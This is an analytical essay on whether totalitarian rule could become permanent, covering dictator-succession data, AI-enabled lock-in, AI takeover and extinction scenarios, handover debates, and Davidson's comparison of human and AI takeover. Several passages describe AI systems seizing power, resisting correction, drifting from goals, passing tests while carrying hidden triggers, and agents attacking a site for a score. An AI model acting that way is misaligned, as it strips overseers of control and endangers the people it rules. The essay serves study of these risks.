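In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian governments, the worst of the twentieth century, were short-lived by nature or by luck. These governments, such as Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China, set out to remake how people live and think. He accepted that ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand less of people, are quite durable.

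Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and fell because it lost a war. Caplan thinks Hitler could have stayed in power for life if he had attacked fewer countries, since he faced no serious opposition at home and his generals were more cautious than he was. A group of officers did try to kill him in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and then their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. These reforms came when conditions were comparatively good, because the new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, which suggests that the old policies could have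 continued.

These leaders also knew that other countries were doing better. Senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can shield its future leaders by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then learns little from abroad and falls behind, perhaps so far that a foreign state can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it, because its officials would have no freer country to envy and no rival to keep up with.

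Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall during the first thousand years, and rises to 25 percent if the number falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, 5 percent would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state.

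AI plays little part in Caplan's estimate. He worried most about brain scans and genetic tests that could find secret doubters among future leaders, and about drugs that could stop a leader from ageing. He thought better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong such rule, because the doubters who ended these regimes were at the top. In a footnote, he responded to Bostrom's suggestion that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. He wrote that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough.

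### What happens when a dictator dies

Caplan had only a few cases, and he treated the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, looked at autocracies of every kind. According to their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), they compared all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 with leaders who lost power in other ways.

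| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

Part of this gap is built into the comparison, since many of the other leaders left because of a coup or a revolt. Leaders in the study who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years. They also left behind colleagues who had already chosen to support them and who would lose their privileges if the system fell. These colleagues usually unite around a successor. Where one man had ruled without a strong party or army, the regime collapsed after his death in 22 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent elsewhere. In Guinea, soldiers seized power within days of President Sékou Touré's death in 1984 and abolished his party. Even when a leader's death brought down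 the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70 percent of the time.

These results do not necessarily contradict Caplan, because the two sides are measuring different things. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same rules. By that standard, the Soviet regime survived Stalin and the Chinese regime survived Mao, although life under both changed enormously. Their leading example shows the same pattern. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power passed smoothly to his prime minister, who kept the authoritarian system but later ended the mass use of forced labour in the cotton harvest. A dictator's death seldom ends the dictatorship, but it gives a successor the chance to change its policies.

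### A dictator who did not age

The political scientist Jacob Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Caplan thinks dictators could rule much longer if medicine stopped ageing. According to the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

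Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. In a transcript that a reader posted under Cotton-Barratt's *Against immortality?* (2022), Sandberg described a statistical model built from databases of political leaders. Authoritarian rulers in the data held power for about 12 years on average, and the model predicted that they would last only about four years longer if they did not age. Most lost power to the ambitious people around them long before old age became a problem.

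Abolishing natural death does little to lengthen a ruler's expected reign while other risks remain high. If a ruler has the same chance of falling every year, the average reign in years is one divided by that chance. A 5 percent chance gives an average of 20 years, and a 0.01 percent chance gives 10,000. Suppose the 5 percent consists of a 3 percent risk of a coup, a 1 percent risk of natural death and a 1 percent risk of defeat by a foreign power. Abolishing natural death leaves 4 percent and raises the average only to 25 years. But if the ruler has already replaced his army with obedient machines, so that nobody can stage a coup, abolishing natural death cuts the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent and raises the average from 50 years to 100.

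Immortality would most help a ruler who has already dealt with the other threats to his rule. In Meduza's interview *A very grim portrait* (2023), Frantz said that strongmen often fall to coups early on, but that after 20 years in office, death becomes the main way they leave.

Cotton-Barratt objected to Sandberg's average on similar grounds. He argued that if only 2 percent of dictators could work out how to hold a country for a thousand years, there would be too few historical cases to show it. Those few would still add about 20 years to the average, more than a typical dictator's reign. We can learn little from past rulers about a regime with a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, because none of them had the means to build one.

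### Making a regime permanent

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how someone might build such a regime. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any individual, and argues that such AI could keep an institution faithful to almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

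A regime like this would need an exact record of what its founders wanted. Written laws and scriptures are poor records, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and answer new questions on their behalf after they died. Because the AI is software, the regime could copy it without loss. A computer may occasionally corrupt a stored digit, but it can compare many copies and restore the digit that appears in most of them. If the copies were on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

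The regime would also need servants who shared its founders' goals. Human officials always have other desires, such as status or survival, whereas AI systems could in principle pursue only the task. Building such systems requires alignment, which nobody has achieved reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think permanent rule requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems would not have to be much cleverer than people, and a regime with no competitors could use slow and expensive ways of checking them. If even the easier version proves too hard, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary human politics.

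AI systems that govern for centuries have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. The regime could guard against this *value drift* by keeping an untouched copy of the original AI. When an unusual decision came up, it would start the copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. The regime could also reset systems that do routine work to a tested state every night. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors that know less about the job but can block anything dangerous.

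Voting can remove random errors. Suppose eleven systems judge each important decision, and each errs 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least six err at once. Adding up the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven errors gives

Σ C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k systems err. The majority would therefore err about 0.03 percent of the time, or once in about 3,400 decisions. With 21 systems it would err about once in 740,000.

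All this depends on the errors being independent. If the eleven systems share a flaw that makes them all err on the same 10 percent of decisions, the majority also errs 10 percent of the time, and voting gives no protection. Even if the shared flaw affects only 1 percent of decisions, the majority errs at least 1 percent of the time, no matter how many more copies are added.

### The price of watching everyone

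Finally, the regime would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world, and consider giving every person a full-time AI watcher. In 2022, eight advanced chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price per watcher, watching eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy.

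However, the cost of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the bill to about 7 percent of world output, or around three times what governments spend on their armed forces. The regime could also manage with much less, since it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

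The paper argues that such a regime is feasible but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. It allows that almost no one may want to found an institution they could never change. It expresses the most confidence about storing values and suppressing rivals. It expresses less about alignment and drift, where it identifies no decisive objection but cannot rule out every source of change. It treats a few million years on Earth as the easiest case, because a regime could last that long by halting all progress.

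A regime could become this secure over time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which rulers who are safe for ten years use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, and then for another forty. Suppose the chance of falling is 20 percent in the first ten years, 10 percent in the next twenty, 5 percent in the next forty, and keeps halving as the periods double. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives about a 65 percent chance that the regime never falls. A regime that faced a fixed yearly risk, however small, would eventually fall.

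These methods don't require the founder to be a machine. The stored values could be those of a democratic constitution, a church or a single family. If a human dictator could get aligned AI, he could use the same backups, resets and watchers as an AI that had seized power for itself.

### Pressures that would be missing

Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it. This fits Caplan's cases, in which invasion ended Nazi rule and the example of richer countries helped to undo the Soviet Union. A stagnant state can also gradually gain science and technology from abroad, but a singleton would have only its own.

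A bad singleton could let its economy decay for centuries, because there would be no rival state to defeat it in war or take in its emigrants. An unwise policy might last as long as the regime, because officials would have no other country's results to compare with their own. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders for this reason. A ruler who feared being replaced would have reason to avoid this, because those societies could show people other ways to live.

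Famine or an epidemic might still make people desperate, even with no foreign example to follow. But desperation alone probably would not bring down a regime policed by machines.

### How permanent rule might fail

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but old programs gradually stop working properly, which programmers call rot. People also change their minds during their lives.

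Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. A city's values change partly because new people replace the old ones, and nobody can restore a citizen's earlier opinions the way they might restore an AI's. Much software degrades because the machines and programs around it change, and a world ruler could forbid those changes. Hanson has a stronger argument when he questions whether an AI's values would be stored in a separate part of the system that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues admit that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and that an AI's might be too.

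An experiment on current systems points to a weakness in the plan to consult an untouched copy. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but when given the records of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often adopted its behaviour and failed to correct it. A copy restarted after 300 years would know nothing about the current world, so it would depend on records kept by systems that might have drifted. The regime could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers, but this would help little if all the records contained the same distortion. The experiment tested today's models on a simple task, so it shows that the problem exists but not how hard it would be to fix.

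Sometimes it would be unclear what counts as drift. Suppose an AI's goal is to cover a desert with solar panels, and the shade from the panels lets grass grow. The original copy may never have considered whether a desert with grass on it is still a desert. Its answer would be a new decision, and thousands of such decisions over centuries could change the regime in ways its founders never intended.

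A regime could avoid most new questions by banning research and keeping society as it is. If it had rivals, though, this would bring back Caplan's dilemma. An AI that ruled one country and stopped learning to protect its goals would fall behind countries that kept learning. If it kept improving itself, it would have to build successors whose goals might differ from its own, and weaker systems would have to judge whether stronger ones were deceiving them. Finnveden and colleagues propose that it improve in small steps and have many testers examine each new system. This might work, but it has not been tried over a long period.

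Hanson adds that a world of immortal competitors is easy to imagine, so a long-lived ruler may always have rivals. MacAskill replies in effect that this could also produce lock-in. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several unchanging powers could permanently divide the world among themselves.

Complex systems can also fail without an enemy planning it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Backups on separate continents would protect a regime from an earthquake, but not from an error that its own maintenance system sent to all of them. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant regime could protect itself, since a single hack might do more damage in a very centralised world.

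No one could confirm from experience that a regime had become permanent. A regime with a 3 percent yearly risk of falling would last about 33 years on average but would still have a 5 percent chance of surviving a century. Surviving a century would therefore be weak evidence that a regime's yearly risk was anywhere near as low as 0.01 percent. These objections make a reign of millions of years very uncertain, but they would be little comfort to people living under the regime, since even one that fell after 500 years would have ruled over twenty generations.

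### A human ruler with an undying executor

MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate his personality closely. Copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and Khrushchev would never have had the chance to close the camps. With this technology, a tyrant's death would no longer limit how long his policies lasted, so Musk's contrast between an evil human who dies and a machine that does not would apply to the tyrant himself but not to his policies.

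However, if the ruler is whoever makes the final decision, the dictator's death would turn this human takeover into AI rule. He can overrule the AI executor only while he is alive. If his children later want to free the prisoners and the executor keeps them locked up, the AI rules, even though a human chose its goals.

The dictator would also be at risk from his own successor. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that most autocrats avoid naming one, because a successor can gather supporters and remove the autocrat early. An AI executor would be a successor that already commanded the army. If the dictator gave it power during his lifetime, he would have to trust it to wait for his death. If he held the power back until the end, he would never see how it governed and could not correct it. An AI ruler could avoid this choice by continuing to run its existing copies, at least until it needed a more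 capable successor.

A living dictator can also change his mind, and some have loosened their rule in old age or under the influence of people close to them. To make his values permanent, he would have to build an executor that resisted such changes, including any he might later want himself. He might prefer to remain free to change his mind and use medicine to live longer. Even if he could live for a thousand years, his rule would still depend on one body, which an accident or an assassin could destroy at any time.

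## What would become of the people ruled

A regime that lasted thousands of years might not have subjects for all that time. Human tyrants have kept most of their people alive because they needed them to grow food, pay taxes and fight. Many also wanted admirers, as Nero did when he played the lyre. A ruler with good enough robots would not need farmers or soldiers, and Drexler feared that such a state would discard its people. A human ruler might still keep some people as an audience. An AI would want an audience only if its training had made praise one of its goals, and even then it might not want a human one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot, trained to delight its users, that ends up making artificial conversation partners because they are easier to delight.

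People could become forced labourers, die out, or live comfortably with no say in anything important. Bales calls this loss of a say *disenfranchisement* and distinguishes it from *incapacitation*, the loss of the ability to build a decent life with food, shelter and friends. Forced labourers would suffer both, while comfortable people would suffer only disenfranchisement, at least for as long as the ruler kept them comfortable.

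### Why a machine might kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, though not because the AI would hate people. A system that could always use more resources for its goal would keep building power stations and factories, and their waste heat alone could eventually make the Earth too hot to live on. People also occupy land and consume energy that the system could use. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another with different goals, which could be the first one's only serious rival.

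Bales points out that an AI that feared a rival might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, rather than kill them. Closing the advanced chip factories would probably be enough for years. But an AI with an open-ended goal would have to keep watching people for as long as they existed, and killing them would end that need.

The need for resources is also a weaker motive than it appears, because nearly all of the solar system's energy lies beyond the Earth. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why an AI that had outgrown the Earth would stay here at all. The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a spacefaring AI would give up very little by leaving it alone. But this helps people only if the AI has some reason to give up even that much. Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument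 in a 2024 essay. He calculated that the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, which is no reason to expect Arnault to give anyone $77.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that an AI might spare people, because one that people had trained could pick up at least a slight concern for them. Slight concern would be enough, since sparing them would take so little of the AI's resources. Soares has objected that the concern would have to be of the right kind. People are fond of the descendants of wolves, but they have bred some of them into pugs, many of which struggle to breathe. An AI that was slightly fond of people might breed them into something it preferred, or store detailed records of them and let the people themselves die.

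An AI that cared only slightly about people would be most dangerous to them at the beginning, when the Earth was all it had. Once it had spread through the solar system, it would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth.

No human tyranny has killed everyone it ruled. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, but they needed the rest to grow rice. Other regimes have tried to exterminate a whole people, usually so that a favoured group could have the land. An AI that wanted the land for itself would have no favoured group to spare.

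### Trade and its limit

Trade might give even a selfish AI a reason to keep people alive. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, a result called *comparative advantage*.

Suppose an AI is covering a desert with solar panels and keeping them clean. In an hour, one of its robots can build 100 panels or clean 1,000. A person can build one or clean 50. The robot is 100 times as fast as the person at building, but only 20 times as fast at cleaning. If the person cleans 50 panels, the robot saves three minutes, in which it can build five more. The AI can give the person two of these in return and keep three. The person could have built only one panel in that hour, and now has two to use or sell.

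Both sides therefore do better by trading than by ignoring each other. But the AI could instead take what the person has. Suppose the land, food and energy that support a person for each hour of work could run a robot for one minute. In that minute the robot would build about 1.7 panels, fewer than the three the AI gains by trading, so the AI is better off trading than taking. Now suppose the AI designs robots that do both jobs ten times as fast on the same power.

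| Panels per hour of the person's work | Old robots | New robots |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the person's cleaning | 5 | 5 |
| AI's gain after paying the person 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI's gain from taking the person's land, food and energy | 1.7 | 17 |

The trade is exactly as good as before, because a new robot needs only 18 seconds to clean 50 panels but could have built five panels in that time. But the resources that keep the person alive are now worth ten times as much to the AI.

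The person could starve even if the AI obeyed the law. If the person rents land, the AI can offer the landlord up to 17 panels for it, while the person's work is worth no more than five. Trade by itself keeps people alive only while their output is worth more than the food, land and energy they use. Once it isn't, they would have to live on property they already owned, and the AI would have to respect their ownership.

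Something like this happened to horses when tractors and lorries took over their work. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about three million by 1960. A horse in 1960 could pull a plough as well as ever, but its work was seldom worth the cost of its hay. Most horses in rich countries today are alive because people enjoy having them.

Even profitable trade can leave the weaker side with little freedom. Bales notes that critics have accused the World Bank, similar institutions and China's Belt and Road investment programme of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. An AI that employed nearly everyone would have at least as much influence over its workers.

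### Subjugation while robots are scarce

While an AI still needed millions of human workers, how it treated them would depend partly on its goals. It could hire them, which Bales thinks would not necessarily spoil their lives and might improve them. But an AI with unlimited ambitions might extract as much work from them as possible.

A ruler's need for labour has sometimes saved lives. Between June 1941 and early 1942, about two million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands, most of them from hunger, cold and disease. As the war continued and German factories ran short of workers, the regime began keeping more prisoners alive to work, although huge numbers still died. Under an AI ruler, this reason to keep people alive would weaken as better robots made human workers less necessary.

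A ruler's need for labour does not protect each labourer, either. Planters in the Caribbean sugar colonies often worked enslaved people to death because buying new captives cost less than raising children. An AI that ruled the whole world could not buy people from elsewhere, but it might not want to raise children either. If it expected to replace its workers with robots within ten years, a newborn would still be too young to be useful when the robots took over. The AI might feed children only to keep their parents working.

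Forced labour would probably end when the machines no longer needed human workers, but this might not free anyone. Slaves and serfs who won their freedom were still useful to somebody, so they could work for wages or rent a farm. People released because robots had replaced them would have nothing to sell to the AI, and would depend on it to leave them enough land to live on.

This phase might never happen. Bales allows that his Goldilocks zone may not exist, and that any AI strong enough to control people may already have no use for their work. But the phase could also last a long time if the AI, like today's systems, were far better at programming than at physical tasks such as mending a pump.

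### The pets of kind owners

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers got control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, be kept as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets would also be a disaster.

He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as *non-domination*. Pettit argues that a power to interfere dominates people only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to respect their interests as those people understand them. A tax that citizens can effectively challenge interferes with their choices without dominating them.

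Pettit's *eyeball test* is a rough way to recognise domination. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, however unequal their wealth. Sparrow argues that nobody could relate this way to a superintelligence, and that people would try to please it as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. He adds that many women and employees already know what it is like to anticipate the wishes of someone who can disrupt their lives on a whim.

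Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI could be useful if it asked people what they wanted and then did it, but he thinks this would not be enough to make them free. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens who still disagree can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. A guarantee that it would never want to harm people would not make them free either, because domination depends on what a ruler can do. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and warns that permanently fixing its motives would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

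This argument against unchecked control is convincing, but it covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. If people kept a reliable way to switch the AI off or replace it, they could challenge its decisions, however clever it was. Sparrow rules this out because he accepts, for the sake of argument, the common assumption that a superintelligence would defeat any attempt to limit its power.

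### Would the same argument condemn God?

Whether life as a pet would be bad matters a great deal to the decision to build superintelligence. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares that decision to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, nobody would need to know the odds of a crash to refuse to board.

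Luck then tests Sparrow's reasoning by putting God in place of the AI. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God's perfect goodness makes no difference, since Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Sparrow's premises therefore imply that we should hope God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that God exists must reject one of them. The writer Christopher Hitchens, who often compared heaven to North Korea, would have accepted the premises.

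A believer in God could still refuse to build the AI. Philosophers can define God as perfectly good, but people would have to judge an AI's goodness from tests, which a model with a hidden trigger can pass. People can also decide whether to build a superintelligence, but not whether God exists. Still, Luck's comparison suggests that much of people's fear of absolute rulers is a fear that they will be ignorant or corrupt. Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described.

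### Good machines and bad governments

Many people have never lived in anything like Pettit's republic. A prisoner in a North Korean labour camp already lives under domination and also goes hungry. The reason Sparrow gives free citizens to refuse rule by a kindly machine is therefore no reason for the prisoner to prefer the camp.

A machine might also restrain people who are not tyrants. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* suggests that machines with better morals than ours might stop people from discriminating in favour of their own group, and says that losing the freedom to behave badly "isn't always a bad thing". Ordinary laws already take away some of that freedom, but citizens can change a law that turns out to be unjust.

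The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog goes further in a guest post for Forethought, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and sometimes change their values as a result. This would avoid locking in today's prejudices. An AI that preserved the values of European governments in 1700 would have preserved slavery. But an AI that revised its values might impose conclusions that nearly everyone rejected, and people would have no sure way to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake.

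A machine could also rule well by interfering very little, like the singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a machine government would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large bureaucracy. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a similarly limited role, which would help the world through the dangerous period when such systems first appear.

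Life under an AI night watchman could be freer than under any past dictatorship, with no censors and no forced labour. But to prevent wars and stop dangerous rivals, the watchman would need the power to detect secret weapons projects and defeat any army. Those powers would also be enough to impose a tyranny, so people would still live under domination unless somebody could take those powers away from the watchman.

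### Materially protected but politically powerless

The writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to benevolent machine rule even when everything goes to plan. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay published on 11 November, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her casually that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, and that this was still much better than everyone dying. She had been in San Francisco for only three weeks but had already found such views common there.

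This outcome is called *handover*. Teslo writes that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) describes them as "materially protected but politically powerless". Teslo asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity would have consented to such a world. She doubts that people could establish that the AI was benevolent in the first place. According to EconoTimes, she adds that people who had given up oversight could not know whether it stayed benevolent, and that later generations might be unable to make their own choices.

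The essayist Scott Alexander is more sympathetic to handover. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from *successionism*, the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Alexander thinks people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. He describes five versions of handover, including a "Night Watchman" and a "President Claude". Teslo thinks he favours "God", in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

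A worldwide referendum could partly answer Teslo's question about consent. But voters who chose an irreversible handover would be deciding for everyone born afterwards, and nobody could reverse the decision a few years later, as voters can after an ordinary election. Every generation makes some choices for its descendants, such as where to build cities and what to write in a constitution, but the descendants can usually change them.

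Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, with a higher share among core staff inside them. The estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic who reject handover, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds Amodei's denial unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepts it as consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks the laboratories have no workable alternative to handover. The only less bad alternative he knows of is to avoid building superintelligence.

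Comfort might not make up for the loss of things worth doing. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who spent a couple of days prompting Claude and set a world record for a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game he had never run. Chess offers some reassurance, since millions of people still play it nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion. But people can enjoy chess even if a computer would play it better, whereas there would be much less point in a parliament that could not change anything.

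People might keep an advisory role. In *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, the AIs would interview people about their values before pursuing ambitious goals. In one imagined interview, a person prefers A to B. The AI offers to make the choice final but predicts that the person would want to read a certain essay first, and the person worries about being manipulated. A human adviser can manipulate people too, but people can dismiss that adviser or ask another one.

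Few tyrannies have offered their subjects safety and comfort in exchange for power, but some paternalistic governments have come close. From 1609 to 1767, Jesuit priests ran mission towns for the Guaraní people in parts of present-day Paraguay, Argentina and Brazil. The missions gave them food and protection from slave raiders, and often only two priests supervised a town of several thousand. Then the king of Spain expelled the Jesuits without asking the Guaraní, and by the early 1800s the missions had lost about half their population. The Guaraní at least had their own town councils and militia, and they knew how to farm. People who had let an AI do everything for 150 years would have much less to fall back on if it failed or stopped looking after them.

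## Whether rule by an AI or by a person would be worse

People under an all-powerful ruler, whether machine or human, would have no say in whether it went on looking after them, just as the Guaraní had no say in whether the Jesuits stayed. Which ruler would be worse depends largely on what each would want. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper on AI-enabled coups, compared the two in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note he first released that January.

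### Why a trained machine might be kinder

Davidson starts with how people and machines get their characters. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish or cruel whenever they could get away with it. People also often gain from bad behaviour during their own lives, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts.

Developers choose what to reward in an AI. They first train a language model to predict text that includes plenty of cruelty. Then people rate its answers, and further training makes it give more of the answers they like, mostly ones that seem helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also record everything the model does. Davidson concludes that current AIs meet human moral standards better than most humans do, and that future ones probably will too.

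He allows that an AI that cares about human welfare could still seek power to promote it. People would still be dominated, but the rule might be mild.

Davidson himself points out a weakness in this argument. Internet text is running out, so developers may increasingly train agents on automatically scored games and software projects. This could teach an AI to dislike running late or to avoid unnecessary steps. An AI with mostly such drives might fill the future with efficient activity that has no value to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eighteen months later in pursuit of a score resemble such an AI more than a kind assistant.

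As a remedy, Davidson suggests training a programming agent inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes rating its conduct as well as its code. He expects AI counsellors to get a lot of training in kindness anyway, and AIs in manufacturing or logistics to get much less. This difference is unfortunate because an AI that runs factories and transport is better placed to seize power than one that gives counselling.

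### Counting only those who seize power

Most people would never try to rule the world, so the average person's character is a poor guide to a tyrant's, and the same is true of AIs. Davidson illustrated this with two bell curves showing how good the values of a human or an AI might be, and a line marking how bad those values would have to be for their owner to seize power. The curve for AIs sits further towards the good end but is much wider, mostly because we don't know what developers will end up building. A future AI might want almost anything, whereas nearly all people like friendship, games and love.

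Davidson's graph has no numbers, but simple ones show how the argument works. Suppose human goodness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. AI goodness has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Both follow a bell curve, and only those below −2 seize power. The average goodness of those who do is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (−2 − μ)/σ.

Here μ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. For AIs, z is −1, φ(z) is 0.242 and Φ(z) is 0.159, so the average among rulers is 1 − 3 × 0.242/0.159, or about −3.6. The average among human rulers is about −2.4, so AIs produce worse rulers even though they are better on average as a group.

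| Group | Average | Standard deviation | Share that seizes power | Average of those who do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |
| AIs that vary as little as humans | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | −2.3 |
| Humans who vary as much as AIs | 0 | 3 | 25% | −3.8 |

The result comes almost entirely from the difference in spread. With these averages, AI rulers come out worse than human ones once the standard deviation for AIs passes about 1.2. But if humans vary as much as AIs do, human rulers come out worse. Davidson thinks the human distribution could have a long tail of very bad rulers, because people differ enormously in how moral they are and those who seize a country for themselves tend to be unusually self-obsessed.

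### Bad values or a lack of restraint

Davidson then objects to his own graph. Someone could want a better world for everyone and seize power to build it, while a thoroughly selfish person might still obey the law. He thinks a seizure of power depends more on whether someone accepts limits, such as laws and other people's property, than on what they would do with power. In an AI, the matching quality is *corrigibility*, the willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to make it kind.

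The example changes greatly if restraint determines who seizes power. Suppose the least restrained 2.3 percent of humans and 16 percent of AIs seize it, the same shares as before. If restraint is unrelated to goodness, these rulers are typical of their groups, averaging 0 for humans and 1 for AIs, so the AI is the better ruler on average. If the correlation between restraint and goodness is 0.5, the averages are nearly equal, at about −1.2 for humans and −1.3 for AIs.

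The AI has a clear advantage if the connection is weaker in machines than in people. With a correlation of 1 for humans and 0.5 for AIs, the averages are −2.4 for humans and −1.3 for AIs. Davidson gives a reason to expect such a difference, which is that corrigibility may be hard to instil for reasons that do not apply to kindness. One of these is instrumental convergence, the tendency of almost any goal, including a kind one, to give an AI some incentive to resist correction.

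Davidson also doubts that AIs would want things people find alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and machines learn. When he posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader objected that trained systems often end up with goals their trainers never intended. Researchers trained one system to recognise tumours in photographs, and it learned to recognise the measuring rulers beside them. Another reader answered that Davidson had claimed only that AIs would care about things we can describe in human terms. But an AI could care about something we can describe, such as measuring rulers, and still build a civilisation that is no use to people.

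### Sadism and revenge

An AI covering a desert with solar panels might kill the people living there, but it would gain nothing from making them suffer. Human rulers have made people suffer for pleasure or revenge. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) gives the example of the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. On his instructions, executioners hanged the plotters with piano wire and filmed their deaths. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again.

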